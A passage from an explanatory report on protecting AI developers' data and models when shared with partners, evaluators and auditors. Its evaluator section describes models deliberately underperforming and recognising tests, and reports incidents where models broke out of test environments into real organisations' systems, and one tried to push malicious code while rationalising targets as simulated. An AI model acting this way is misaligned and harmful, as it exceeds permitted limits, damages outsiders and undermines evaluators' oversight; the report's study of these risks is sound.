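5. The enclave runs the grader on the traces and produces a list of grades.
6. Somebody at Alder reviews the list to see that it contains only grades, then releases it to Dale.
7. The enclave shuts down and erases its keys, which makes any remaining encrypted copies unreadable.

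Alder can calculate the most information that the output could reveal. If each trace gets one of four grades, a grade carries two bits, so 20,000 grades carry 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, compared with 20 gigabytes for the traces in the earlier example. But 5 kilobytes could still hold around 50 API keys of 100 characters each, and a dishonest grader could hide them in a list of grades that looks normal to a reviewer. Alder could reduce this risk by releasing only the average grade for each group of 100 traces. It also needs to limit the number of sessions, because each one can reveal more information.

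The limit holds only if the agreed program has no flaws, since attestation proves which program is running but not that it is safe. It also depends on the chip, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around enclaves, some by measuring side effects such as timing and others by attaching equipment to a machine they controlled. Updates can fix some of these flaws, but chip makers often don't claim that enclaves stop physical attacks. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could also fake the attestation. Alder's traces are therefore safest on a machine in Alder's own building, although Dale then has to trust Alder not to tamper with the hardware.

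Enclaves also take effort to run. Charnock and colleagues note that all the parties have to be online at once, and expect that privacy-preserving tools such as enclaves will need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can use them reliably at scale. (Their use by outside evaluators comes next.)

### Markers that reveal the source of a leak

A developer can give each partner a slightly different copy of a file, with small changes in wording or an invented detail. If the file turns up elsewhere, the differences show whose copy leaked. These changes don't stop anyone from reading or selling the file, though they may deter a partner that expects to be caught. The developer can trace the leak only if it finds the leaked copy, which may never happen if a rival uses it privately.

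Markers in agent traces can reveal a leak even when nobody finds the leaked file. Xu and colleagues added unusual patterns of behaviour to traces, so that a system trained on them would show the same patterns. Their tests detected 93.6% to 100% of the systems trained on marked traces, with false alarms in at most 1.9% of cases.

Even that false-alarm rate is a problem when there are many partners. Suppose a developer gives 100 partners different markers and tests a suspicious model for all of them. If each test has a 1.9% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the developer has an 85% chance of wrongly implicating at least one of the 99 innocent partners. Requiring two independent markers to match would reduce that chance to about 3.5%, but at the lowest detection rate it would identify the real source only 88% of the time. Two partners could also compare their copies and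 remove the differences. A correct match shows whose copy leaked, but not whether the partner sold it, lost it to a thief or passed it to a careless fourth party.

### Which method suits which data?

Most grants need a combination of methods, because a typical partner handles several kinds of data.

| Data | Suitable methods | What a leak can reveal | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics on how customers use a model | Differential privacy | Overall patterns, and a limited amount about any one record | The unit covers everything that one customer contributed |
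| Agent traces for training | Redaction while recording, early deletion | Recent traces and any secrets that redaction missed | The partner keeps no older copies |
| Examples for people to label | Small samples with few fields | The samples the partner still holds | The partner deletes each sample after use |
| Records for testing software | Artificial records made without real ones | Nothing about real customers | Nobody adds real records for convenience |
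| A large dataset that a partner's program has to process | Enclave with a small, reviewed output | At most the size of the output multiplied by the number of sessions | The chip and the agreed program are sound |
| Training methods and labelling guidelines | Only the part each partner needs, with a marker | The parts that leaked | Nobody collects the other parts from other partners |
| A single secret document | Reading room, or no access | What a visitor remembers or writes down | Visitors can't photograph or copy it |
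| The name or location of an unreleased model | Random code name, alongside normal access controls | The code name | Nothing the partner holds links it to the model |

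## How much access can outside evaluators safely be given?

A developer can remove the secrets from a dataset before sending it to a labelling firm, but an evaluator often needs what the developer would prefer to leave out. The evaluator has to question a version of the model that doesn't refuse to learn whether it could help someone build a weapon. Knowing how the filters around the model work also helps in judging their effectiveness. The version that doesn't refuse and the details of the filters would both be unusually valuable to a thief.

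### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues describe access by what an evaluator can do with the model, what information the developer shares and how much time the evaluator has. They combine these into three levels. At the black-box level, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies, including the model's written reasoning. The grey-box level adds access to some of the model's internal values, and the white-box level gives access to all of them. These values include activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output.

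| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can find | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A version that doesn't refuse, filters it can switch off, a description of how the filters are built; at least 20 working days | Dangerous abilities and obvious weaknesses | A way to use the model without refusals; the design of the filters |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the filters' verdicts, the methods of the developer's own tests; at least 20 working days | Abilities that prompting alone doesn't bring out; more precise measurements | The model's size and design; training examples and tricks that defeat the safeguards |
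| White-box | Also activations, gradients, the filters themselves, the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports; more than 20 working days | Hidden behaviour, such as doing badly on a test on purpose | Parts of the model itself; training methods; prompts written to attack the filters |

Log-probabilities help evaluators detect rare behaviour that repeated questioning can miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a short question once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. But if the API returns the probability of each token in that answer, the evaluator can multiply them to get the one-in-1,000 figure directly. This doesn't work for long tasks that a model could complete in countless ways.

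A model that has learned to refuse a task may still be able to do it. Evaluators with fine-tuning access can check by training the model on examples of compliance and then measuring its ability. Someone who stole the weights could train the model the same way, so a developer that takes weight theft seriously needs someone to run this test.

White-box access matters most if a model might deliberately underperform. A model that hides an ability looks the same from outside as one that lacks it, but its activations may differ. The evidence for this comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

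The time limits come from an EU code of practice (the next section covers its legal status). Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, each had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

The danger doesn't rise evenly with the level of access. A model that never refuses and a description of the filters are among the worst things an evaluator could lose, and the black-box level already includes both. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, but that adds little for someone who already has a version that never refuses. The grey-box level mainly adds information about the model's size and design, which researchers had already worked out for several OpenAI models through an ordinary API in 2024.

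### Is security a good enough reason to refuse?

That comparison supports the main claim of Charnock and colleagues, that grey-box access "is unlikely to pose significant security risks" and that safeguards such as non-disclosure agreements and API access can address most of the remaining risk. But it does so only for a developer that has already granted full black-box access. The case for the safeguards relies more on practice in other industries than on any record of how often AI evaluators leak information.

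Brundage and colleagues would go further. Their own four-step scale ranks audits by how much confidence they provide. At the top step, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest step and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two are not yet feasible. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When developers share more, they usually do so under one-off contracts that the public can't see, and they can influence what the evaluator examines, when it does so, and what it publishes.

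Developers have real grounds for caution. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. But information that is too dangerous to publish may still be safe to share with a few people under contract. Anthropic uses the limits on what it can publish as an argument for giving evaluators deep access, since they can examine the evidence privately and publish their conclusions.

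Attackers do target evaluators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for several developers, had two security incidents in spring 2026. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole an API key in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to get internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. The stolen key worked only with public models. If METR had used one key for everything, the same theft could have given the attackers access to an unreleased model.

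Whether such risks justify refusing access depends on who else already has it. Models with reduced safeguards are the clearest example. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), some early-access partners already work with models whose cyber safeguards are reduced, and partners with access to Claude Mythos 5 use a model without them. When others already have such a model, giving it to one more careful evaluator adds little to the chance that somebody misuses it. The added risk is greater if the evaluator gets the model weeks before anyone else.

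The argument from trade secrets is also weaker than it looks, because labelling firms already hold some of the same secrets and, like evaluators, may work for several rivals. People who sign non-disclosure agreements still remember what they have learned. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, which would slow the spread of knowledge but not stop it.

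Few partners need details of the filters, however, so giving an evaluator the exact thresholds, or a collection of prompts that get past the filters, creates a risk that hardly existed before. Developers have sometimes decided that the benefit outweighed this risk. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, several versions of their filters, along with design details, known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned. This doesn't show that every evaluator should get the same information, because a government body may have better security than a small non-profit.

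Refusing access also carries security risks. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to results METR published in March 2026. Keeping outsiders away from those systems would have protected the details of the monitoring, but it would also have left the vulnerabilities for someone else to find.

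Security is therefore a good reason to withhold particular items from particular evaluators and to control how they access the rest. But it is a weak reason for refusing deep access altogether when the developer has given dozens of commercial partners models with fewer safeguards. Staff time may be a more honest objection, since the few people who can prepare the accounts, answer questions and supervise visits are usually busy just before a release.

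### The incidents at Irregular and the UK institute

Between January and July 2026, models reached strangers' real computer systems during tests involving two evaluators. The tests caused harm, or nearly did, without exposing any developer secrets. Both cases involved prompts, replies and missing safeguards, which all belong to the black-box level. The three levels measure how deeply an evaluator can look into a model, but they don't cover what the model can reach from the evaluator's machines.

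Irregular builds simulated networks and tests how well AI models can break into them. Its clients include Anthropic and OpenAI. In some of its tests, a model had to find a piece of hidden text, the "flag", on another machine in an invented company's network. The network should have been cut off from the internet, but it wasn't. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in July and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

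In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, a January break-in that had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond the original tests, and found nothing else as severe.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which CyberScoop covered in August, confirms that the internet access was unintentional. It says that in the best-documented case, staff checked that no real company had the same name as their invented one, but they missed a little-known website with that name, and a few models attacked it. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The two companies may be counting different things, but outsiders can't tell from their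 accounts how many of Irregular's tests had the fault.

The UK institute's *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026) describes 122 runs of a simulated break-in with seven models. The institute left internet access on because real attackers have it, and turned off the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could do at their best. In ten runs, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

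Responsibility was divided differently in the two cases:

| | Irregular's tests of Claude | The UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Irregular's environment had it by mistake; neither side checked | The institute allowed it on purpose |
| Missing safeguards | Anthropic ran the models without its usual cyber filters | The institute turned the filters off, as a trusted tester may |
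| Instructions | Anthropic's prompt told Claude it had no internet access and set no limits on where to search | The institute didn't forbid attacks on outsiders, and errors in some prompts made the task look impossible |
| Monitoring | Anthropic mostly checked samples of transcripts afterwards | General security monitoring, with nothing built to watch the test |
| Discovery | Anthropic, months after the first incident | The institute, within about three days |

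The models' behaviour was also partly responsible. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude was too ready to explain away evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they more often recognise that they are being tested. If the second explanation is right, evaluators can't count on newer models behaving better outside a test.

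In Irregular's tests, Anthropic wrote a prompt for a sealed network, but Irregular supplied an open one. Either organisation could have found the mismatch by trying to load a web page from inside the test. Irregular now plans to write down the set-up and assumptions of each test with its clients. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is sensible, because a developer is still responsible for what its model does when it relies on a partner to contain it.

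Time pressure may also have contributed to the incidents. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced ones, often after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security alarms don't help much because a model that is supposed to attack systems sets them off constantly. A rushed evaluation also leaves less time to check that the test environment is properly isolated, though developers tend to treat long evaluations as riskier because access lasts longer.

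These cases don't show that testing is safer when developers do it in-house. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. Anthropic's review of its internal tests also found several faulty set-ups that models had made use of, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. The evidence supports stricter rules for any place where a model runs without safeguards, whoever owns the machines.

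Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. It has since resumed them, and now asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run the test in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and keep the API key outside it.
- Check the seal before each evaluation, including by having the model try to escape under close human supervision.
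- Make sure the task has a solution, since a model that can't finish looks for other routes.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions the model may use, as instructions and not as descriptions of the environment.
- Watch each run live, and stop it if the model leaves the permitted area.

Keeping the key outside also protects the developer, because a model that breaks out of the test, or an outsider who breaks in, finds no credential to take. Sealing the network makes the test somewhat less realistic, because evaluators can't see how a model would use the internet in an attack. The UK institute has decided to require its staff to justify internet access each time, with finer controls on where the traffic can go.

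### Arrangements that limit the risk

A temporary account is the simplest protection. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, permit only what the evaluator's role requires and record every file the evaluator opens. Because access expires, even a longer evaluation adds little risk from a stolen key. At the 2% yearly chance of compromise used earlier, the chance that a thief gets a working key is about 0.04% during a one-week evaluation and about 0.15% during one of 20 working days. Expiry protects only the model, and documents that an evaluator has copied stay at risk until somebody deletes them.

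For grey-box and some white-box tests, the developer can offer probing tools through an API and keep the weights on its own servers. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The evaluator sends 500 prompts of each kind. The developer's server runs the model on them, trains a small program to separate the two groups using the model's activations, tests that program on new prompts, and returns a single accuracy figure. A result near 50% suggests that those activations contain no usable difference between the groups, while 95% suggests that the model distinguishes them. The evaluator never receives the activations, which a thief might use to reconstruct part of the model.

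The drawback is that evaluators have to trust the server to run the test they requested, and can run only the kinds of test the developer has built tools for. An enclave can reduce the need for that trust by proving which program ran, but it makes more work for both sides. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. That would limit a leak, but the evaluator would need some way to check the summary.

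Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic went much further in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in its offices on company equipment. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, adds that they have roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that the company encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. This arrangement probably gives access to more information than the white-box level, which Charnock and colleagues had called experimental nine months earlier.

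The arrangement has several security advantages. Files can stay on machines that Anthropic manages, Anthropic can close the six accounts in minutes, and a thief who breaks into METR's own systems shouldn't find Anthropic's documents there. If any of the six people were compromised, the damage could be large, as it could be with a senior employee. But six people are far easier to screen and monitor than the thousands who, by one security executive's estimate, could probably use Claude Mythos Preview through its approved organisations.

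The same controls can weaken the evaluation. A company that owns the evaluators' laptops may be able to see what they are investigating, and if it can close their accounts quickly, it can also do so because it dislikes their questions. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. A contract that fixed the length of access and the grounds for ending it would reduce this problem with little loss of security.

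Evaluators can also be given wide access for a single purpose. In its investigation of the Irregular incidents, which runs for an initial eight weeks, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period in question and to interviews in which Anthropic's staff may share confidential information. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a smaller outside inquiry into OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

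An evaluator with deep access could also leak secrets when it publishes its report. A developer can reasonably ask to check a draft for secrets, but a right to block the whole report would also let it hide criticism. The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have been changing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In an earlier, separate review published that May, METR (2026) found that one of the company's reports didn't adequately support its conclusion.

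Under the October terms, Anthropic has no veto. According to Сизов, the company can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR may comment publicly on the cuts and whether they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered. Similar terms applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data. METR was allowed to disclose whether any finding depended heavily on something Anthropic had removed. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

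Readers still have to take part of such a review on trust. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a particular problem for AI because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control, and researchers can't develop standards from judgements if they never see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a shortened one to the public. This would let more people check the evidence, but each additional copy could also be stolen.

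## What do certificates, contracts and laws add?

Many of the controls described so far depend on the partner, which has to pay for them. Suppose Dale, the firm that grades traces for Alder, could spend $30,000 a year on better security and cut its yearly chance of a breach from 2% to 1%. A breach would cost Alder $5 million and Dale $100,000. The spending would prevent an average loss of $51,000 a year (1% of $5.1 million), so it is worthwhile for the two firms combined. But Dale would save only $1,000 of that, so it probably won't spend the money.

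### Two firms that can infect each other

Partners whose systems are connected also put one another at risk. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) show in *Interdependent Security* how this can discourage a firm from protecting itself even against its own losses. Their main example is airlines that transfer luggage to one another, but the same reasoning applies to two connected partners, Brook and Dale.

An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a breach that starts on its own systems and costs it $1 million. It also has a 10% chance of passing a breach on to the other firm, which would cost that firm $1 million. Protection costs $185,000 and stops breaches that start at home, but not those that arrive from the other firm. A firm that has already had a breach loses nothing more from another. The expected costs, in thousands of dollars, are:

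| | Dale protects itself | Dale does not |
|---|---|---|
| Brook protects itself | Brook 185, Dale 185 | Brook 285, Dale 200 |
| Brook does not | Brook 200, Dale 285 | Brook 280, Dale 280 |

If Dale protects itself, Brook should too, because protection lowers Brook's cost from 200 to 185. If Dale doesn't, protection would raise Brook's cost from 280 to 285. Protection is worth 200 to Brook when Dale is safe but only 180 when Dale isn't, because Brook might have suffered the loss through Dale anyway. The firms can therefore settle into either of two stable outcomes. Both may protect themselves at a cost of 185 each, or both may stay unprotected at 280 each, even though they would prefer the first outcome.

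If protection costs 210, neither firm will buy it whatever the other does, and both will pay 280. More connections weaken the incentive to buy protection. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, a firm with ten unprotected neighbours would gain only about 70 from protecting itself.

Liability changes the result. If Brook had to pay for breaches it passed to Dale, staying unprotected would cost it 200 for its own losses and up to 100 for Dale's. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that Brook would then buy protection at any price below 300, or below 280 if Dale is unprotected too, because some of the breaches would overlap. But liability requires proof of where a breach came from, which can be hard to get. Investigators took many months to trace the suitcase after the Lockerbie bombing, and Cursor has not specified which of the two intrusions at Fireworks exposed its key.

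Making protection a condition of access avoids that problem. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could require protection and let its members refuse to deal with anyone who lacks it. A developer can likewise refuse keys to unprotected partners. In the example, the threat of losing access worth just over $5,000 a year would be enough to make Brook protect itself even if Dale did not. If protection cost 210, the access would have to be worth more than $30,000.

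The chances in this example are much higher than real ones, and real protection can be partial. The model also keeps the chances fixed, whereas real attackers may move on to whichever firm is still unprotected. Protection also costs some firms more than others. Kunreuther and Heal show that if the costs differ enough, one firm will protect itself and the other will not. A large hosting firm and a small application builder could easily end up in this position.

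Lawsuits by the people whose data leaked may add little pressure. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), five proposed class actions were filed against Mercor within about a week of it disclosing the March breach, and one covers more than 40,000 people. A survey of settlements from 2018 to 2021 found typical payouts of $1 to $5 per person, or $40,000 to $200,000 for 40,000 people. Mercor was valued at $10 billion. The payout could be much higher because the stolen data reportedly included identity documents and Social Security numbers. However, these suits do not compensate a developer for a lost training method.

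### What a certificate covers

A developer can enforce a condition of access only if it can tell which partners meet that condition. Many developers rely on a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets criteria for security, availability, correct processing, confidentiality and privacy, but only the security criteria are mandatory.

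A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls are well designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, typically three to 12 months according to the compliance company Secureframe. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* puts the usual period at 12 months, with a range of six to 18.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An auditor checks that an organisation has a system for identifying its risks, choosing controls and correcting failures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits each year. It applies only to the parts of the organisation named in its scope, which may not include the team that handles a developer's data.

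Both documents can give a developer some confidence that a partner removes former employees' accounts or reviews its logs, but neither shows that a particular folder is free of passwords. A SOC 2 report can also leave out the controls of the partner's own suppliers, so Alder could read Brook's report and learn nothing about how Cove stores error reports.

The documents also go out of date. Suppose Dale's Type 2 report covers January to December and reaches Alder in February. If Dale moves its traces to a new hosting firm in March, Alder may wait eleven months for a report that covers the move. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend stating the conditions under which each finding holds, and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions change. A developer's contracts could similarly require a new review whenever a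 partner changes its hosting or starts to hold a new kind of data.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies prepare for these audits. In *Delve* (March 2026), an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the company of fabricating evidence and relying on auditors who approved reports without proper checks. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the allegations include that audit conclusions were written before the observation period had ended, and that some controls were marked effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or incident response tests.

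On 5 April two plaintiffs filed an amended complaint in Texas against Mercor, Delve and the company behind LiteLLM, the library whose compromise led to the Mercor breach. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the plaintiffs allege that Delve produced at least 494 fabricated compliance reports from identical templates. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications through Delve and displayed them to users. No court has found any of the defendants liable.

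Delve denies the central accusation. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it issues no compliance reports, that independent licensed auditors reach the final opinions, and that its pre-written policies and board minutes are only starting points for customers to edit. It also argues that reports based on the same standards will naturally resemble one another.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, stopped automation that interacted with audits, and offered customers free repeat audits. Kaushik also says that the accusations came from an attacker who bought Delve's product under false pretences and stole internal data. Even if that is true, the stolen documents could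 still be accurate, so it doesn't settle whether the reports were sound.

Delve is partly right about resemblance, since two companies can reasonably use the same list of controls, but they are unlikely to need identical risk assessments and tests. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that the AICPA considers a firm's audits substandard if they aren't designed around each client's risks and so have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures. The article doesn't name Delve, but it quotes an AICPA official who said some accounting firms were relying too heavily on outside compliance platforms.

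The AICPA has asked the accountants who review other firms' work to look more closely. Where they see warning signs, they may compare about five SOC 2 audits by different partners in the same firm. But each firm is reviewed only once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so a careless auditor could issue many reports in between. The AICPA has also proposed stronger rules on evidence and risk assessment, but these were not final as of 22 August, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

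It is unclear whether an honest audit would have protected Mercor. The attackers had stolen LiteLLM's publishing credentials. A good auditor might have noticed weak control over them, but companies with sound audit reports lose credentials too. The plaintiffs treat LiteLLM's decision to leave Delve after the breach as an implicit admission that its certifications were inadequate. The decision is weak evidence of that, because any company might leave a supplier facing such accusations.

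A developer can still catch some bad reports with little effort. ComplianceHub.Wiki advises asking for the full report instead of accepting a badge on a website, checking the auditor's standing, and being suspicious of several certifications bought together for under $15,000 in under 60 days. A company can't honestly finish a Type 2 report covering three months within 60 days of installing its controls.

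### Do questionnaires and ratings predict breaches?

Developers also send partners security questionnaires or buy ratings from companies that scan a partner's systems from outside. Outside scanning did fairly well in its best-known academic test. Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, combined 258 features of organisations' networks, such as misconfigured servers and spam sent from their addresses. Their program correctly flagged about 90% of the organisations that went on to have a reported incident, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others.

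When breaches are uncommon, most of the partners flagged at those rates will not have one. Suppose a developer scans 1,000 partners, of which 20 will have a breach within a year. The program flags 18 of the 20, but also 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 flagged partners, or about 16%, will have a breach, so a developer that dropped all 116 would mostly be dropping safe partners. The scan is still useful for deciding which partners to examine first, since only two of the 884 it passes will have a breach.

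The study is old, and AI partners may be harder to rate. A twelve-person company may run everything on rented cloud machines, leaving little for an outside scan to detect. Such scans also can't find a password in a private folder of traces.

Questionnaires can cover what scanners can't detect, but they depend on honest and informed answers. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' questionnaire answers with their claims and found that some controls, especially secure system settings, were associated with fewer incidents. Those clients could lose their cover if they gave a false answer, so they had more reason to answer carefully than a partner filling in one of many questionnaires that year. The firmware developer who was wrong about what a leaked GitHub key gave access to might well have given a wrong answer in good faith.

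### Contract terms

A contract can give a partner reasons to behave well that a certificate does not, but the wording matters.

If a contract requires a partner to report a breach within 24 hours, the deadline should start when the partner first suspects that someone has reached the developer's data or credentials. Confirming what was stolen can take weeks, so a deadline that starts only then is of little use. Starting earlier produces some false alarms, but replacing a key unnecessarily usually takes little work. With such a deadline, Uber would have heard from Fireworks about two days sooner, though perhaps still too late to protect the drivers' data.

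**Limits on sub-suppliers.** The partner should list the companies that will handle the developer's data, ask the developer before adding one, and put the same duties into its own contracts with them. The list has to include services that receive data incidentally. In the earlier example, Brook probably wouldn't think of Cove as handling Alder's credentials, because Brook never meant to send them there.

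A contractual right to see a partner's access logs after an incident is often more useful than a yearly tour of its office. This only works if the partner keeps logs, so the contract also has to specify what the partner must record and how long it must keep the records. Small partners may struggle if every customer sends its own inspectors. Several developers could share one inspection, provided the inspectors don't pass one developer's secrets to another.

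A signed statement that the partner has deleted the data creates liability if it is false, but it doesn't prove that no copy survives in a backup. The developer is better protected if it encrypts the files and holds the key itself. It can then destroy the key to make every encrypted copy unreadable, but any decrypted copies the partner saved will still be readable.

**Liability caps.** Suppliers commonly limit their liability to the past year's fees. If Alder pays Dale $400,000 a year, Dale can lose at most $500,000 from a breach, including $100,000 of its own losses. Halving the 2% chance of a breach would then save Dale an average of $5,000 a year, far less than the $30,000 it would cost. The spending would pay off only if Dale's liability to Alder were at least $2.9 million.

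The size of the parties affects who gets these terms. A leading developer can usually impose them on a labelling start-up, but a small developer that rents computers from Amazon has to accept most of Amazon's standard terms. A partner may also sign a demanding contract without being able to fulfil it.

### When the partner cannot pay

Raising the cap may not help if Dale has only $1 million. Dale can't pay more than that whatever the contract says, so halving the chance of a breach is worth at most $10,000 a year to it. After a large breach, Dale would go bankrupt and leave Alder with most of the loss. A small firm may have less reason than a large one to be careful with a $50 million secret, because once a loss exceeds everything the firm owns, a bigger loss costs it nothing extra.

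Insurance can provide the missing money. Alder could require Dale to carry a $5 million policy that pays for harm to customers, since a policy that covers only Dale's own costs wouldn't help Alder. Better security would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $50,000 a year, so the insurer could offer a discount larger than the $30,000 the security costs. But even with better security, the policy would cost Dale at least $50,000 a year on average. Dale probably wouldn't buy it unless Alder required it and paid enough for the work to cover the premium.

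Insurance can also make a firm careless if the insurer can't see how the firm behaves. Kunreuther and Heal point out that a firm's own insurer usually pays for its loss, no matter who caused it. In their two-firm example, an insurer that covers only Brook would offer a discount of 180 for protection that costs 185, because Brook could still suffer a breach through Dale. A single insurer covering both firms could require both to protect themselves and give each a discount of 200. Kunreuther and Heal still conclude that insurance and liability won't necessarily produce enough protection, and that regulation, taxes or an industry association may be needed.

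An insurance policy often has a single limit for all claims in a year. If Dale serves four developers and each loses $5 million in one breach, a $5 million policy gives them $1.25 million each. It is also unclear which AI losses insurers will cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require leading developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. Even when insurance pays, it can fully reimburse fraudulent charges but can't restore the secrecy of a training method that a rival has learned.

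### The main rules

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Developers of the most capable models had to meet the Act's security duties from 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could start fining them a year later.

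Signatories must name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including insiders and outside criminals. They must restrict access to the weights of unreleased models to the people and software that need it, and screen employees and contractors who could obtain those weights. They have five days to send the EU's AI Office a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights. These commitments focus on weights, so a leak of labelling guidelines from a firm like Mercor could easily fall outside them.

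California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. An entire model could therefore be stolen through a hosting firm without the developer having to report the theft under this law.

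NIS2 is an EU directive on cybersecurity that member states had to write into national law by October 2024, though many were late. In January 2026, the Commission proposed amendments to simplify it. The directive applies mainly to medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud and data-centre companies. They must consider the security of their direct suppliers. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These deadlines are much shorter than those in the Code, but a warning to the authorities doesn't necessarily reach the developer whose key was stolen.

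NIST's SP 800-161, revised in 2022, gives the most detailed guidance on suppliers. It recommends ranking them by how much damage they could cause, putting security requirements into contracts, and having suppliers pass those requirements on to their own subcontractors. NIST wrote it for US government agencies, and private companies can choose whether to follow it.

### RAND's five security levels

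None of these rules includes a simple scale for how secure a developer should be. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, provides one with five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably keep from stealing a model's weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
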